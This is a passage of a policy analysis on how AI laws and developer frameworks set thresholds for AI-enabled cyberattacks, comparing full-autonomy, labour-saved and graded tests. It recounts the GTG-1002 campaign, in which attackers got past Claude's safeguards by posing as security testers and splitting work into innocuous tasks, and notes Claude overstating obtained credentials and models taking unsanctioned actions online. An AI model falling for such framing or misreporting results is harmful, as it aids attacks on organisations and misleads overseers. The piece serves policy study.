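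No court or regulator appears to have interpreted the phrase yet. The closest things to public interpretations are lawyers' summaries, and they differ. Davis Wright Tremaine shortens the clause to "an unsupervised cyberattack", which would exclude an attack with any supervision. Future of Privacy Forum keeps the word "meaningful" and writes of acting "without meaningful human intervention". Neither argues for its version, so a developer can't rely on either.

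### Who would decide

The developer is the first to decide whether an attack it learns of meets the definition, and it reports the attack if so. That decision requires knowing how the operator behaved, but the developer sees only one side of the relationship. Its records might show that the agents paused for ten minutes and then received an instruction to continue. They won't show whether a person read anything in the meantime or whether a program sent the instruction.

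Members of the public can also report incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. The Attorney General can then sue, and only a judge's ruling in such a case would settle what "meaningful" means.

California has provided few ways to settle the question sooner. From 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to three definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but the definition of catastrophic risk is not one of them. New York could settle the question more easily, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services may write rules to implement the RAISE Act and could use them to explain what counts as meaningful. From 2028 the office must also produce annual reports, which may recommend changes to the law. Developers covered by the Act have 72 hours to report an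 incident once they reasonably believe one has occurred, which leaves little time to work out what an operator did.

From 2028, Illinois also requires an annual independent audit of whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements for its framework. A developer that tests only for unsupervised attacks might meet those requirements, because the definition covers no other hacking. It could then pass the audit without testing for supervised campaigns.

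### Token involvement in European data protection law

The same problem has come up with older laws. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the article is read literally, one click by a bank employee would be enough to exempt a loan refusal.

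In guidelines revised in February 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection authorities, warned that a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If employees routinely apply an automated result without influencing it, the decision is still solely automated.

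The Court of Justice of the EU went further in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely people were to repay their debts, and a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned that people would otherwise be less protected, because the rule would not cover the agency, and the lender, which it did cover, didn't have the information needed to explain the score.

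European authorities have interpreted "solely" to cover cases where a person was only nominally involved, even though the word seems to exclude any human role. California's phrase, "no meaningful," makes it easier for a judge to disregard token roles. A California court isn't bound by the European interpretation, but it would find the test of whether the person had actual influence workable. An operator who approves whatever the agents propose has no such influence, so the attack would count as unsupervised.

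The test gives a worse result when the operator is competent. An operator who reads the agents' findings, understands them and redirects the work has authority, competence and influence, so the involvement is meaningful and the attack falls outside SB 53. That result makes sense in data protection, where a careful employee protects the applicant from a bad automated decision, but in a hacking campaign a careful operator helps the attack succeed. If SB 53 adopted the European test, it would cover attacks whose operators contribute nothing but still miss those whose operators contribute most.

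Evidence is also a problem. The Working Party expected companies to record how far people were involved in a decision and at what stage, and regulators can ask for those records. For a criminal campaign, the only such records are the developer's logs, which are only a partial record.

### What happened when employers judged their own coverage

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves employers to decide whether a person was involved enough in a hiring decision to keep a tool outside the law. Since July 2023 the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion,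 or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means, including human judgement.

An employer whose recruiters consider the score alongside other things can therefore conclude that the law doesn't apply. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (about 5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 per cent). The researchers could not conclude that the rest were breaking the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that their recruiters' role exempted them. Outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

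The study can't show how many employers relied on their recruiters' involvement, so it is weak evidence about human-involvement conditions. It is better evidence about laws that let companies judge for themselves whether they are covered. SB 53's incident reporting rules combine both features.

### Criminals and developers

An operator running a hacking campaign has no duties under SB 53 and already faces prosecution for the attack. Such operators therefore have little reason to add human approvals to escape the law's definition, unlike companies that might add a token reviewer to escape Article 22. They will include a person when it helps the campaign or when they distrust the agents, and the attack may then fall outside the definition by accident. This makes the condition less open to manipulation than Article 22, but doesn't reduce the number of attacks it misses.

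Developers are more like the New York employers. They have a reason to prefer the narrower definition, since a report takes work and may bring unwelcome attention, and they hold most of the evidence. A developer could even design its agents to always wait for a user's approval. This would be a sensible precaution for lawful users, but it would also let the developer argue that no attack through the product was unsupervised. Under the European test, that argument would fail if the user's click had no influence, but SB 53 doesn't yet have such a test.

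The comparison has limits. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and researchers, journalists and their own employees watch them far more closely than anyone watches an ordinary employer. A large developer must publish a framework whatever it thinks of its models' risks, so a missing framework is an obvious violation. Employees who report concerns have legal protection. A developer can be penalized for lying about catastrophic risk, but the act exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, which would probably protect a developer that read "meaningful" generously and explained why.

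Incident reports lack most of these checks. California exempts them from public records requests, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals once a year. Wright's students could at least visit each employer's website. If the first total is zero, readers won't be able to tell whether no catastrophic attack took place or a developer left one out because it decided that a person's ten-minute reviews were meaningful involvement.

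## The case for drawing the line at full autonomy

The case for a full-autonomy threshold rests on the idea that a campaign with a human operator can be stopped through that person. Police can arrest the operator, a developer can close the operator's account, or the operator can lose their nerve. On this view, even if supervised campaigns do harm, developers and legislatures should reserve their strictest rules for AI that can't be stopped through an operator.

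No company or lawmaker appears to have published a full defence of this position. OpenAI has explained why it reserves its Critical level for new kinds of threat, but the argument about arrest and most of the argument about clear rules are reconstructions. The view that monitoring can deal with supervised misuse draws on a remark by Stein-Perlman and on what Anthropic and OpenAI do. Stein-Perlman doesn't advocate full-autonomy thresholds, and he thinks OpenAI's Critical cyber level "sounds extremely high".

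### A new kind of threat

OpenAI reserves its Critical threshold for threats "with no ready precedent". For hacking, the argument is that better tools have always made skilled attackers more productive, so an AI that lets one person do the work of ten continues an existing trend. Only an AI that can attack without human involvement breaks that trend, because the number of attacks then depends on money and computing power instead of the number of skilled attackers.

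The argument best supports Critical's extra requirement of safeguards during development. Before release, a model that needs a skilled operator to finish an attack is dangerous only if an employee or a thief operates it, whereas one that can finish alone might do damage without anyone wanting it to. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has already had to respond to incidents in which frontier models took unsanctioned actions on the open internet. OpenAI doesn't explicitly link autonomy to development safeguards, but it writes that its approach to Critical models must withstand both malicious people and misaligned models.

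This justifies a full-autonomy threshold better for misaligned models than for criminals, because OpenAI's worry about "unilateral actors" applies equally to one person directing many agents.

OpenAI's "net new" requirement also weakens the argument, because a change in scale, cost or actor can satisfy it. A defender could reply, with support from the framework, that this requirement only decides which areas OpenAI tracks and that the Critical threshold requires a larger change. But it is hard to see why a new scale or a new kind of actor should be enough to make hacking a tracked area, yet count for so little at the Critical level.

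The NCSC expects most of the damage to come from scale. In its 2026 annual review, it described AI as making attacks "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute, and at greater scale", according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the danger was that attackers could now find and exploit far more long-neglected weaknesses, not that AI had invented new ways to attack. A threshold that requires new kinds of attack could remain unmet while these attacks increase.

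More attacks would not necessarily cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it, however. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2026, and few if any such attacks cause close to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Martin (2026) also reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws.

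### Whether attacks still need skilled people

A full-autonomy threshold is easier to defend if advanced attacks will need skilled people for years. In May 2025, the NCSC forecast in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would need to remain involved. "Unlikely" comes from a fixed scale of probabilities, where it means a higher probability than "remote chance", a term the NCSC uses elsewhere in the same assessment. The NCSC also warned that technical surprise was likely.

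The espionage campaign GTG-1002, which Anthropic detected that September, fits the forecast. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude, Anthropic's model, sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

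Tests in 2026 suggest that the obstacle is shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

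Outside the laboratory, the NCSC has recorded several incidents since September 2026 in which attackers used autonomous tools to break into organisations and disrupt their work. These attacks were automated but not advanced. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports rise in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers exploited simple weaknesses, not new flaws. Although the tools are described as autonomous, an operator may still have reviewed their work.

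The forecast has therefore not clearly failed, since the advanced intrusion that models carried out alone was in a simulation, and the real-world intrusions that attackers have automated were simple. But relying on the forecast to justify leaving supervised campaigns out of a threshold would be risky. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC now expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure, which they could do with or without an operator.

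The dates offer some support for a full-autonomy threshold. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical just under a year after Anthropic detected GTG-1002. If full autonomy follows dangerous supervised campaigns by only about that long, the threshold isn't very late. The comparison is rough, because the two models came from different companies and GTG-1002 did nothing close to severe harm.

### Someone to arrest

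A hacking campaign with human checkpoints includes a person who may fear prison, change their mind or inform on the others. This may be the best defence of SB 53's condition on hacking, although the committee that analysed the bill didn't offer it. Prosecutors already have someone to charge if a person supervised the attack, but without a supervisor, the developer may be the only party the state can question.

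The difference is smaller than it looks, because most fully autonomous attacks would also have a person behind them. OpenAI's strategy clause lets a person set the goal, and police can arrest someone for launching an attack as well as for supervising one. Only a model that acts against everyone's wishes leaves nobody to deter. But an operator who returns to checkpoints five times for each target has more occasions to hesitate, and probably leaves more traces, than one who types a single instruction.

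GTG-1002's operators could have called off an attack when they decided whether to move from reconnaissance to intrusion, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to keep. Anthropic doesn't mention anyone doing so. One campaign run by professionals is poor evidence about how a nervous amateur would behave, but professionals may be the more likely source of severe harm.

Professionals are also harder to arrest. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and shared what it knew with the authorities, but it reports no arrests. Courts in the victims' countries can seldom reach people whose own government employs them. According to Computer Weekly, Horne has said that three-quarters of the past year's attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure can be traced to hostile states. That figure includes attacks that did not use AI.

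Tracing an attack to a state still has value, because other governments can respond with sanctions or public blame. But that puts pressure on the state rather than the operator, and it works equally well if there was no operator. In 2025, the NCSC expected that cooperation between skilled hackers and AI would make malicious activity harder to identify and track, unless defenders had effective AI of their own. So investigators may not find an operator even when there is one.

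The argument from arrest is most persuasive for criminals who live within reach of the police and run many small campaigns. It is least persuasive for a single catastrophic attack, because an arrest would come only after the damage was done.

### A line that is hard to argue away

A developer that has spent a lot on a model has an incentive to conclude that it falls below a threshold. Requiring the AI to do everything leaves less room for this bias than requiring it to do a percentage of the work, because the percentage depends on what people count.

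GTG-1002 shows how the human share of the work can depend on how it is measured. Anthropic estimated that people supplied 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. In one phase that it describes as an example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time was between about 1 and 14 per cent. A hypothetical rule that applied when people supply less than 10 per cent of the work would not cover the campaign if reviewers counted effort, but might well cover it if they counted minutes.

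People who distrust a developer have a particular reason to want a rule that leaves little to the developer's judgement. Stein-Perlman, who expects OpenAI to do "whatever leadership wants", called its High cyber level "pretty vague" and considered its Critical level extremely high in the same post. OpenAI was choosing between a lower threshold that reviewers can dispute and a clearer one that models reach late.

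Even the clearer threshold requires judgement. Lawyers already disagree about the wording of SB 53, and OpenAI has described its own Critical level in two different ways. Zero Energy adds a difficulty, because even when a model passes a test with no human help, reviewers may still have to decide whether it would succeed against real, defended systems.

A yes-or-no test can also give little warning before a model passes it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the Zero Energy network, but the next model, Astra, succeeded in every completed run. A developer that recorded only unaided successes on that network would have had no warning from Sol's results. OpenAI acted on Astra before it was certain of the model's level, so it didn't depend on such a test.

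### What the lower levels already cover

A framework could leave supervised campaigns out of its top level without much harm if a lower level covered them. This argument fits OpenAI fairly well, because its safeguards against misuse begin at High and it prepares for each new model as though the model might reach that level.

OpenAI has only one such level, however. In 2025 it dropped the terms "low" and "medium" from its framework because it had made no operational use of them, so the framework has no capability threshold below High. It also remains unclear whether High covers a model that mainly helps people. SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features*, for example, interpreted High narrowly, as covering only automation.

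Models below High might matter too. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said that malicious groups "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm" and that capable mid-tier systems can give them a meaningful advantage (Help Net Security, *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, 2026). OpenAI concludes from this that it should keep its safeguards and equip trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt, not that it should lower its thresholds.

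The argument fails for the American state laws, which have no milder category for an attack that a person meaningfully supervised.

### Monitoring and bans as the alternative

A supervised campaign usually runs through accounts, takes time and repeats similar steps, so a developer can watch for it, close the accounts and improve its filters. For models that people can use only through a developer's servers, Stein-Perlman thought that "probably small-scale misuse will happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse". The developer could then withdraw the model. For this reason, he called hacking and biological misuse "relatively low-stakes".

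OpenAI accepts a similar claim as one way to show that a model is safe enough to release, namely that its monitors can stop or catch malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. Its April 2026 cybersecurity plan lists measures for this, including stricter blocking, lower usage limits, new identity checks and removal of access, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. Since 2025 OpenAI has also handled political persuasion outside its framework, through rules on how its models behave, bans on campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse. However, it removed persuasion from the framework because persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, which hacking does meet.

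GTG-1002 is a useful test of this approach. Anthropic detected the campaign because the activity was so sustained. Over the next ten days, the company's investigators worked out the campaign's extent, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The attackers had targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It then improved its automated filters for hacking and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

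This supports Stein-Perlman's prediction, because Anthropic noticed the campaign while the damage was still limited. But the attackers had already got into some organisations. They had told Claude that they were security professionals testing defences, and had split the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. The bans may not have ended every intrusion, since Anthropic found signs that the attackers had passed their access to other teams. It is also impossible to tell from this case how many campaigns Anthropic missed.

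Stein-Perlman argued that a good record with past models isn't much reassurance where even one team's misuse would be unacceptable. Monitoring suits campaigns that grow gradually, not an operator who needs only one success. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has warned that "relying on detection alone after the fact" won't be enough. He was referring to models that misbehaved in developers' own tests, but detection also comes late if the first successful attack does most of the damage.

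OpenAI's High threshold obliges the company to show that its monitoring works, so monitoring isn't really a substitute for a threshold. Without such an obligation, a developer can still monitor its users, as Anthropic did, but it decides for itself how much effort is enough.

### Models that no developer can monitor

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the original developer can't see what they do with it or ban them. The NCSC has observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining such models, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that attackers who use autonomous hacking tools often pair them with open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. A security firm counted 10,848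 services running these tools, although some presumably belong to legitimate testers.

A defender of full autonomy can reply that a broader threshold wouldn't help here either. If OpenAI applied its strictest safeguards to models that make supervised campaigns possible, an attacker could still use another developer's open model. OpenAI wrote in its April plan that frontier cyber capability was unlikely to remain concentrated.

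The reply doesn't hold for a developer deciding whether to release its model's weights. It can't withdraw them later, so it has to act on whatever dangers it recognises before release. If its only threshold is full autonomy, it could publish a model that lets one operator run a very large campaign, and it would have no accounts to close if someone ran one.

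## The case for counting the human labour a model saves

A developer that acts only when its models reach full autonomy might already have released a model that lets a single hacker do the work of a team. Stein-Perlman raised this worry about OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, writing that AIs might "massively boost humans" before they automated attacks.

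Stein-Perlman made his objection in one sentence and offered no alternative wording. But he was content with OpenAI's High threshold for AI research, which OpenAI defines by how much a model helps its researchers, and wrote that models below it weren't scary in that category. He doesn't draw the comparison himself, but it suggests an answer to his objection.

The case for counting saved labour rests on the idea that harm depends on what a person and a model can do together. A company loses the same data whether the agents that broke in worked alone or waited for someone's approval. A partial-automation threshold therefore measures how much labour, cost, time or skill the model removes.

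Later events give the objection some support. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 five months before OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The attackers used Anthropic's model, and Anthropic had no threshold for hacking. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) listed the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks only as something to keep assessing, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has no entry for hacking in its table of thresholds. But GTG-1002 fell far short of severe harm, so it shows only that this kind of help can come before a model reaches the threshold.

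### How developers measure help with AI research

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI research when its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The threshold doesn't require the model to be able to do any research by itself.

OpenAI describes the Critical threshold as fully automated AI research, but it accepts either of two signs that a model has reached it. One is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. A laboratory could reach that speed while people still chose the experiments and checked the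 results. OpenAI's exploit clause for cybersecurity does not allow for this kind of human involvement.

Anthropic has moved towards measuring how much models speed up AI progress. Its policy originally had one threshold for AI research, which a model could reach by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling. Effective scaling is Anthropic's measure of progress, which combines growth in computing with improvements in algorithms. In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two and required stricter security for the acceleration threshold.

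In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace a junior researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. This weakens the claim that full automation is easier to test, because Anthropic struggled to say whether a model could do all of a job even within its own company.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy, which it says it did mainly because of competition between developers. In the July 2026 version, a model reaches the research threshold if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate. Anthropic compares the new rate with the one it would expect without significant AI help and with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that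 automation caused much of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing alone.

Anthropic clarified in April that doubling meant twice the progress, not twice the productivity of each researcher. If computing and algorithms would normally improve a model's effective scale ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would improve it 81-fold, because two years of progress would fit into one. Anthropic notes that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Similarly, halving the labour per hacking attack doesn't necessarily double the harm.

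Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes both kinds of test. A model reaches Google's acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google recommends stronger security for the automation level but acts before a model reaches it.

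These AI research thresholds are an imperfect model for hacking, because a developer can watch its own researchers more easily than it can watch hackers. Google says it may judge whether a model has reached its research levels partly from its own progress, since it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does. For other dangers, it assumes that outsiders may try harder than its testers to get results from a model. A speed test also detects a change only after it has happened. OpenAI calls its fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator, and the equivalent for cybersecurity would be a rise in successful attacks, which the threshold should help prevent.

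### Finding the steps that AI makes cheaper

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to look for labour savings in hacking before attacks happen. It argues that the main danger of advanced AI in hacking is a sharp fall in the time and expertise attacks require. Some stages of an attack have always required so much of either that only well-resourced groups could attempt them. Finding an unknown flaw, for example, can take an expert months.

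Their method borrows from the way economists measure inflation, by pricing a fixed basket of goods. The researchers assembled a basket of seven typical types of attack, including phishing and malware, based on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and other incident records. For each type, they used detailed records of past breaches and experts' estimates of relative cost to find the bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers the most.

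Testers then try the model on those bottlenecks and measure how long it takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and whether it can repeat the task across many targets. They combine the results into a score for how far the model could reduce the resources that attacks require. The researchers also distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous. In a supervised campaign that uses familiar methods, the uplift is mostly in throughput.

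When they ran their tests on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, it solved 11 of 50 challenges, including one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that the models of early 2025 mainly made attackers faster and let them do more, without giving them breakthrough abilities. That result is long out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but it suggests that a threshold that covered only new kinds of attack would have missed the help that models were already giving.

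*Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) presents the method as a guide for defenders choosing what to protect, and doesn't propose a threshold. Turning the method into a threshold takes another step, because a large saving at one stage can be a small saving overall. Suppose a team spends 100 hours on each target, 30 of them on building a working exploit. A model that cuts those 30 hours to 3 leaves the team with 73 hours of work, a saving of about a quarter. To cut the total tenfold, the model would have to help with almost every time-consuming stage. The number of challenges a model solves doesn't show the overall saving either, since it measures what the model did alone.

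### Two sample clauses

The two clauses below are illustrations and do not come from any law or company framework. Each uses OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology, a field in which OpenAI's High threshold already counts help given to novices.

> **Labour clause (illustration).** A model reaches this threshold if experienced hackers using it can break into reasonably hardened organisations with at most a tenth of the skilled human time per target that they would need with 2021 tools, and succeed at least as often.

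> **Skill clause (illustration).** A model reaches this threshold if at least half of people with a basic technical background and no hacking experience can use it to complete break-ins that only experienced professionals could complete with the tools of 2021.

The labour clause needs its condition about success because a model could otherwise qualify by helping hackers fail faster. The skill clause specifies "at least half" because Stein-Perlman also complained that it was unclear whether OpenAI's biology threshold meant enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them.

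In the invented campaign, the operator spends 50 minutes on each target. If the same job took 500 minutes of skilled work in 2021, the saving is exactly tenfold. The table applies both clauses to that campaign and some variations on it. All the figures are hypothetical, and every case assumes reasonably hardened targets and an unchanged attack success rate.

| Case | Labour clause | Skill clause |
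|---|---|---|
| An expert spends 50 minutes on a job that used to take 40 hours, and novices can't do the expert's part | Met (48 times less time) | Not met |
| An expert spends 50 minutes on a job that used to take 4 hours, and novices can't do the expert's part | Not met (about 5 times less) | Not met |
| Most novices can complete a professional's 40-hour job, but take 60 hours, and experts save little | Not met | Met |
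| The model completes a professional's 40-hour job from one instruction that anyone could write | Met | Met |
| The model drafts reports and saves an expert a third of the time | Not met | Not met |

An expert who can attack 48 times as many targets is dangerous even if novices gain nothing, so a framework would need both clauses, joined by "or". Because these clauses also cover attacks that take a single instruction, a developer using them wouldn't need a separate full-autonomy threshold for familiar attacks. It might still want one for misaligned models, where the concern is that the AI will act without being asked.

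Anthropic uses a version of the skill test for new biological and chemical weapons, assessing whether a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. A similar clause for hacking would cover a competent criminal group that lacks one rare expert, a case that both sample clauses might miss.

GTG-1002 is harder to classify. If the agents did only work that people would otherwise have done, Anthropic's estimate of the human share implies a five- to tenfold saving, and the campaign would meet the labour clause only at the top of that range. But the agents may have done a lot of searching that no human team would have bothered with, in which case the real saving was smaller. The human share of the work is therefore a poor measure of the labour saved. To measure the saving, a reviewer has to know how long people would have taken without the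 model, and a later section explains how to find out.

### Choosing the number and the baseline

Hacking doesn't suddenly become dangerous when a model cuts the human labour involved tenfold. Developers that measure how much a model helps have chosen different thresholds and baselines, and some have avoided setting a number.

| Threshold | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AI research, High | A mid-career assistant for every researcher | 2024 |
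| OpenAI, AI research, Critical (speed test) | Five times as fast | 2024 |
| Anthropic, AI research (speed test) | Twice the rate of progress | Progress without significant AI help |
| Google, AI research, acceleration level | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates |
| Anthropic, new biological and chemical weapons | Replaces a scarce specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google, cybersecurity | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |

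One reply is that safety rules contain many arbitrary numbers. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but a model just below that isn't assumed to be harmless. An arbitrary line does less damage if a developer starts preparing before the model reaches it. OpenAI says it will begin work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and Google sets lower "alert thresholds" to prompt early preparation. Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI doesn't specify a safety margin, so its preparation depends on someone noticing in time. With a tenfold clause, a developer could begin preparing at fivefold.

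Counting the labour saved also gives outsiders a figure to check. Reviewers may disagree about whether the saving is eightfold or twelvefold, but they are estimating the same quantity.

The baseline can matter more than the size of the threshold. If a developer compared each model only with the one before it, four releases in a row could each make hackers 1.8 times as productive. None would come near a tenfold threshold, though together they would make hackers more than ten times as productive. Measuring every model against the same fixed year would count that combined gain.

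But a fixed baseline year becomes harder to use as time passes. Defences change, so testers would have to guess how a team with 2021 tools would fare against today's networks. Fewer people will remember how to work without AI. Eventually almost every new model, including those anyone can download, will meet the threshold, so it will no longer help a developer decide which of its models need the most protection.

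OpenAI deals with part of this problem separately. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but it must first confirm that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Google likewise considers what other public models can do. A developer could therefore use the old baseline to classify a model and the current state of the market to decide how much protection it needs. But each company could then use its competitors' weak safeguards to excuse weakening its own.

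### Ordinary tools and honest users

Scanners, scripts and ready-made attack kits already save hackers a lot of labour, and nobody regulates them as catastrophic risks. If saving labour were enough to cross a risk threshold, a developer would have to treat a good programming tool as dangerous.

Ordinary software also saves labour, but the baseline mostly accounts for this because the tools of 2021 included scanners and attack kits, and only savings beyond them count. It doesn't settle how to treat ordinary software written since then. An agent may owe much of its speed to a newer scanner, and a tester would have to work out how much the model itself contributed. Anthropic faces the same problem in AI research and asks only whether a substantial part of the acceleration is plausibly due to automation, which is looser than a percentage test but probably more honest.

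Security testers also use these models, and a model that makes an attacker ten times as productive may do the same for a tester. This weakens the comparison with biology. Anthropic justified its threshold for helping novices make weapons partly by arguing that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match. In cybersecurity there is such a reason, and Google cites automated defence as one of its reasons for not recommending higher security at its cyber level.

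This is a good reason to set the bar for hacking higher than for weapons, or to give trusted defenders wider access once a model reaches it. It isn't a reason to count only what the model does alone, because an autonomous model helps defenders too. Defence also takes time to spread. An attacker can use a new model on the day of its release, while a small company may take months to fix the flaws the model finds.

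### Adding a floor on harm

A threshold based only on labour saved could be triggered by a model that cuts the work needed for petty fraud tenfold. Google's cyber level avoids this problem by requiring enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Expected harm is the damage an attack would do multiplied by the chance that it happens, so a model that makes a minor crime much easier would stay below the level.

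A floor on harm also provides a way to choose the percentage. Suppose a team of ten has 15,000 working hours a year and needs 100 hours for each target. It can attack 150 targets a year, and if each break-in causes $2 million in damage, the total is $300 million. To reach $1 billion, the figure in SB 53, the team would need to attack 500 targets, which it could do if a model cut the labour per target by a little over threefold. A clause that required a tenfold saving would therefore be too lenient.

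The result is very different under OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Causing $200 billion in damage would take 100,000 targets at $2 million each, and the model would have to cut human labour nearly 670-fold, leaving the team nine minutes for each target. That threshold is so close to full autonomy that a developer would gain little from the more complicated test.

That conclusion depends on the assumed damage per break-in and number of teams. If each break-in did $200 million in damage, as an attack on a major company or a power grid might, the team would need only 1,000 targets and about a sevenfold saving in labour. If 67 such teams used the model, a tenfold saving for each would bring their combined damage to about $200 billion.

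A developer therefore has to decide whether to count the total harm from everyone who might use its model or the harm from one campaign at a time. The total is a better fit for estimating expected harm, whereas SB 53 applies to single incidents. Google's definition of its cyber level doesn't specify how many attackers to assume or how much damage counts as severe, so outsiders can't work out how much labour a model would have to save to reach it.

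## The case for graded levels of autonomy

A model either meets a full-autonomy threshold or doesn't, and the same goes for a clause that requires a tenfold saving in labour. A graded scale has several levels, and a developer adds safeguards as its models reach higher ones. On such a scale, a model that can run a hacking campaign with five short approvals per target ranks just below one that needs none, whereas under a full-autonomy threshold it has the same status as a model that can only tidy up a hacker's notes.

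### Changes that a yes-or-no test misses

Anthropic's measurements of its own research show that AI can take on much more of the work without reaching full autonomy. In September 2026 the company published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading, or AL4, means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. None of the measured work had reached AL5, so a test for full autonomy would have given the same result in both months.

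In November, after studying Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It also concluded that AI couldn't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's risk report for missing the possibility of such a substantial acceleration before full automation.

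The estimate is rough: thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to check. Research also differs from hacking. But AI had a large effect here while people still supervised, which is what supporters of grading expect from supervised campaigns.

### Four scales, level by level

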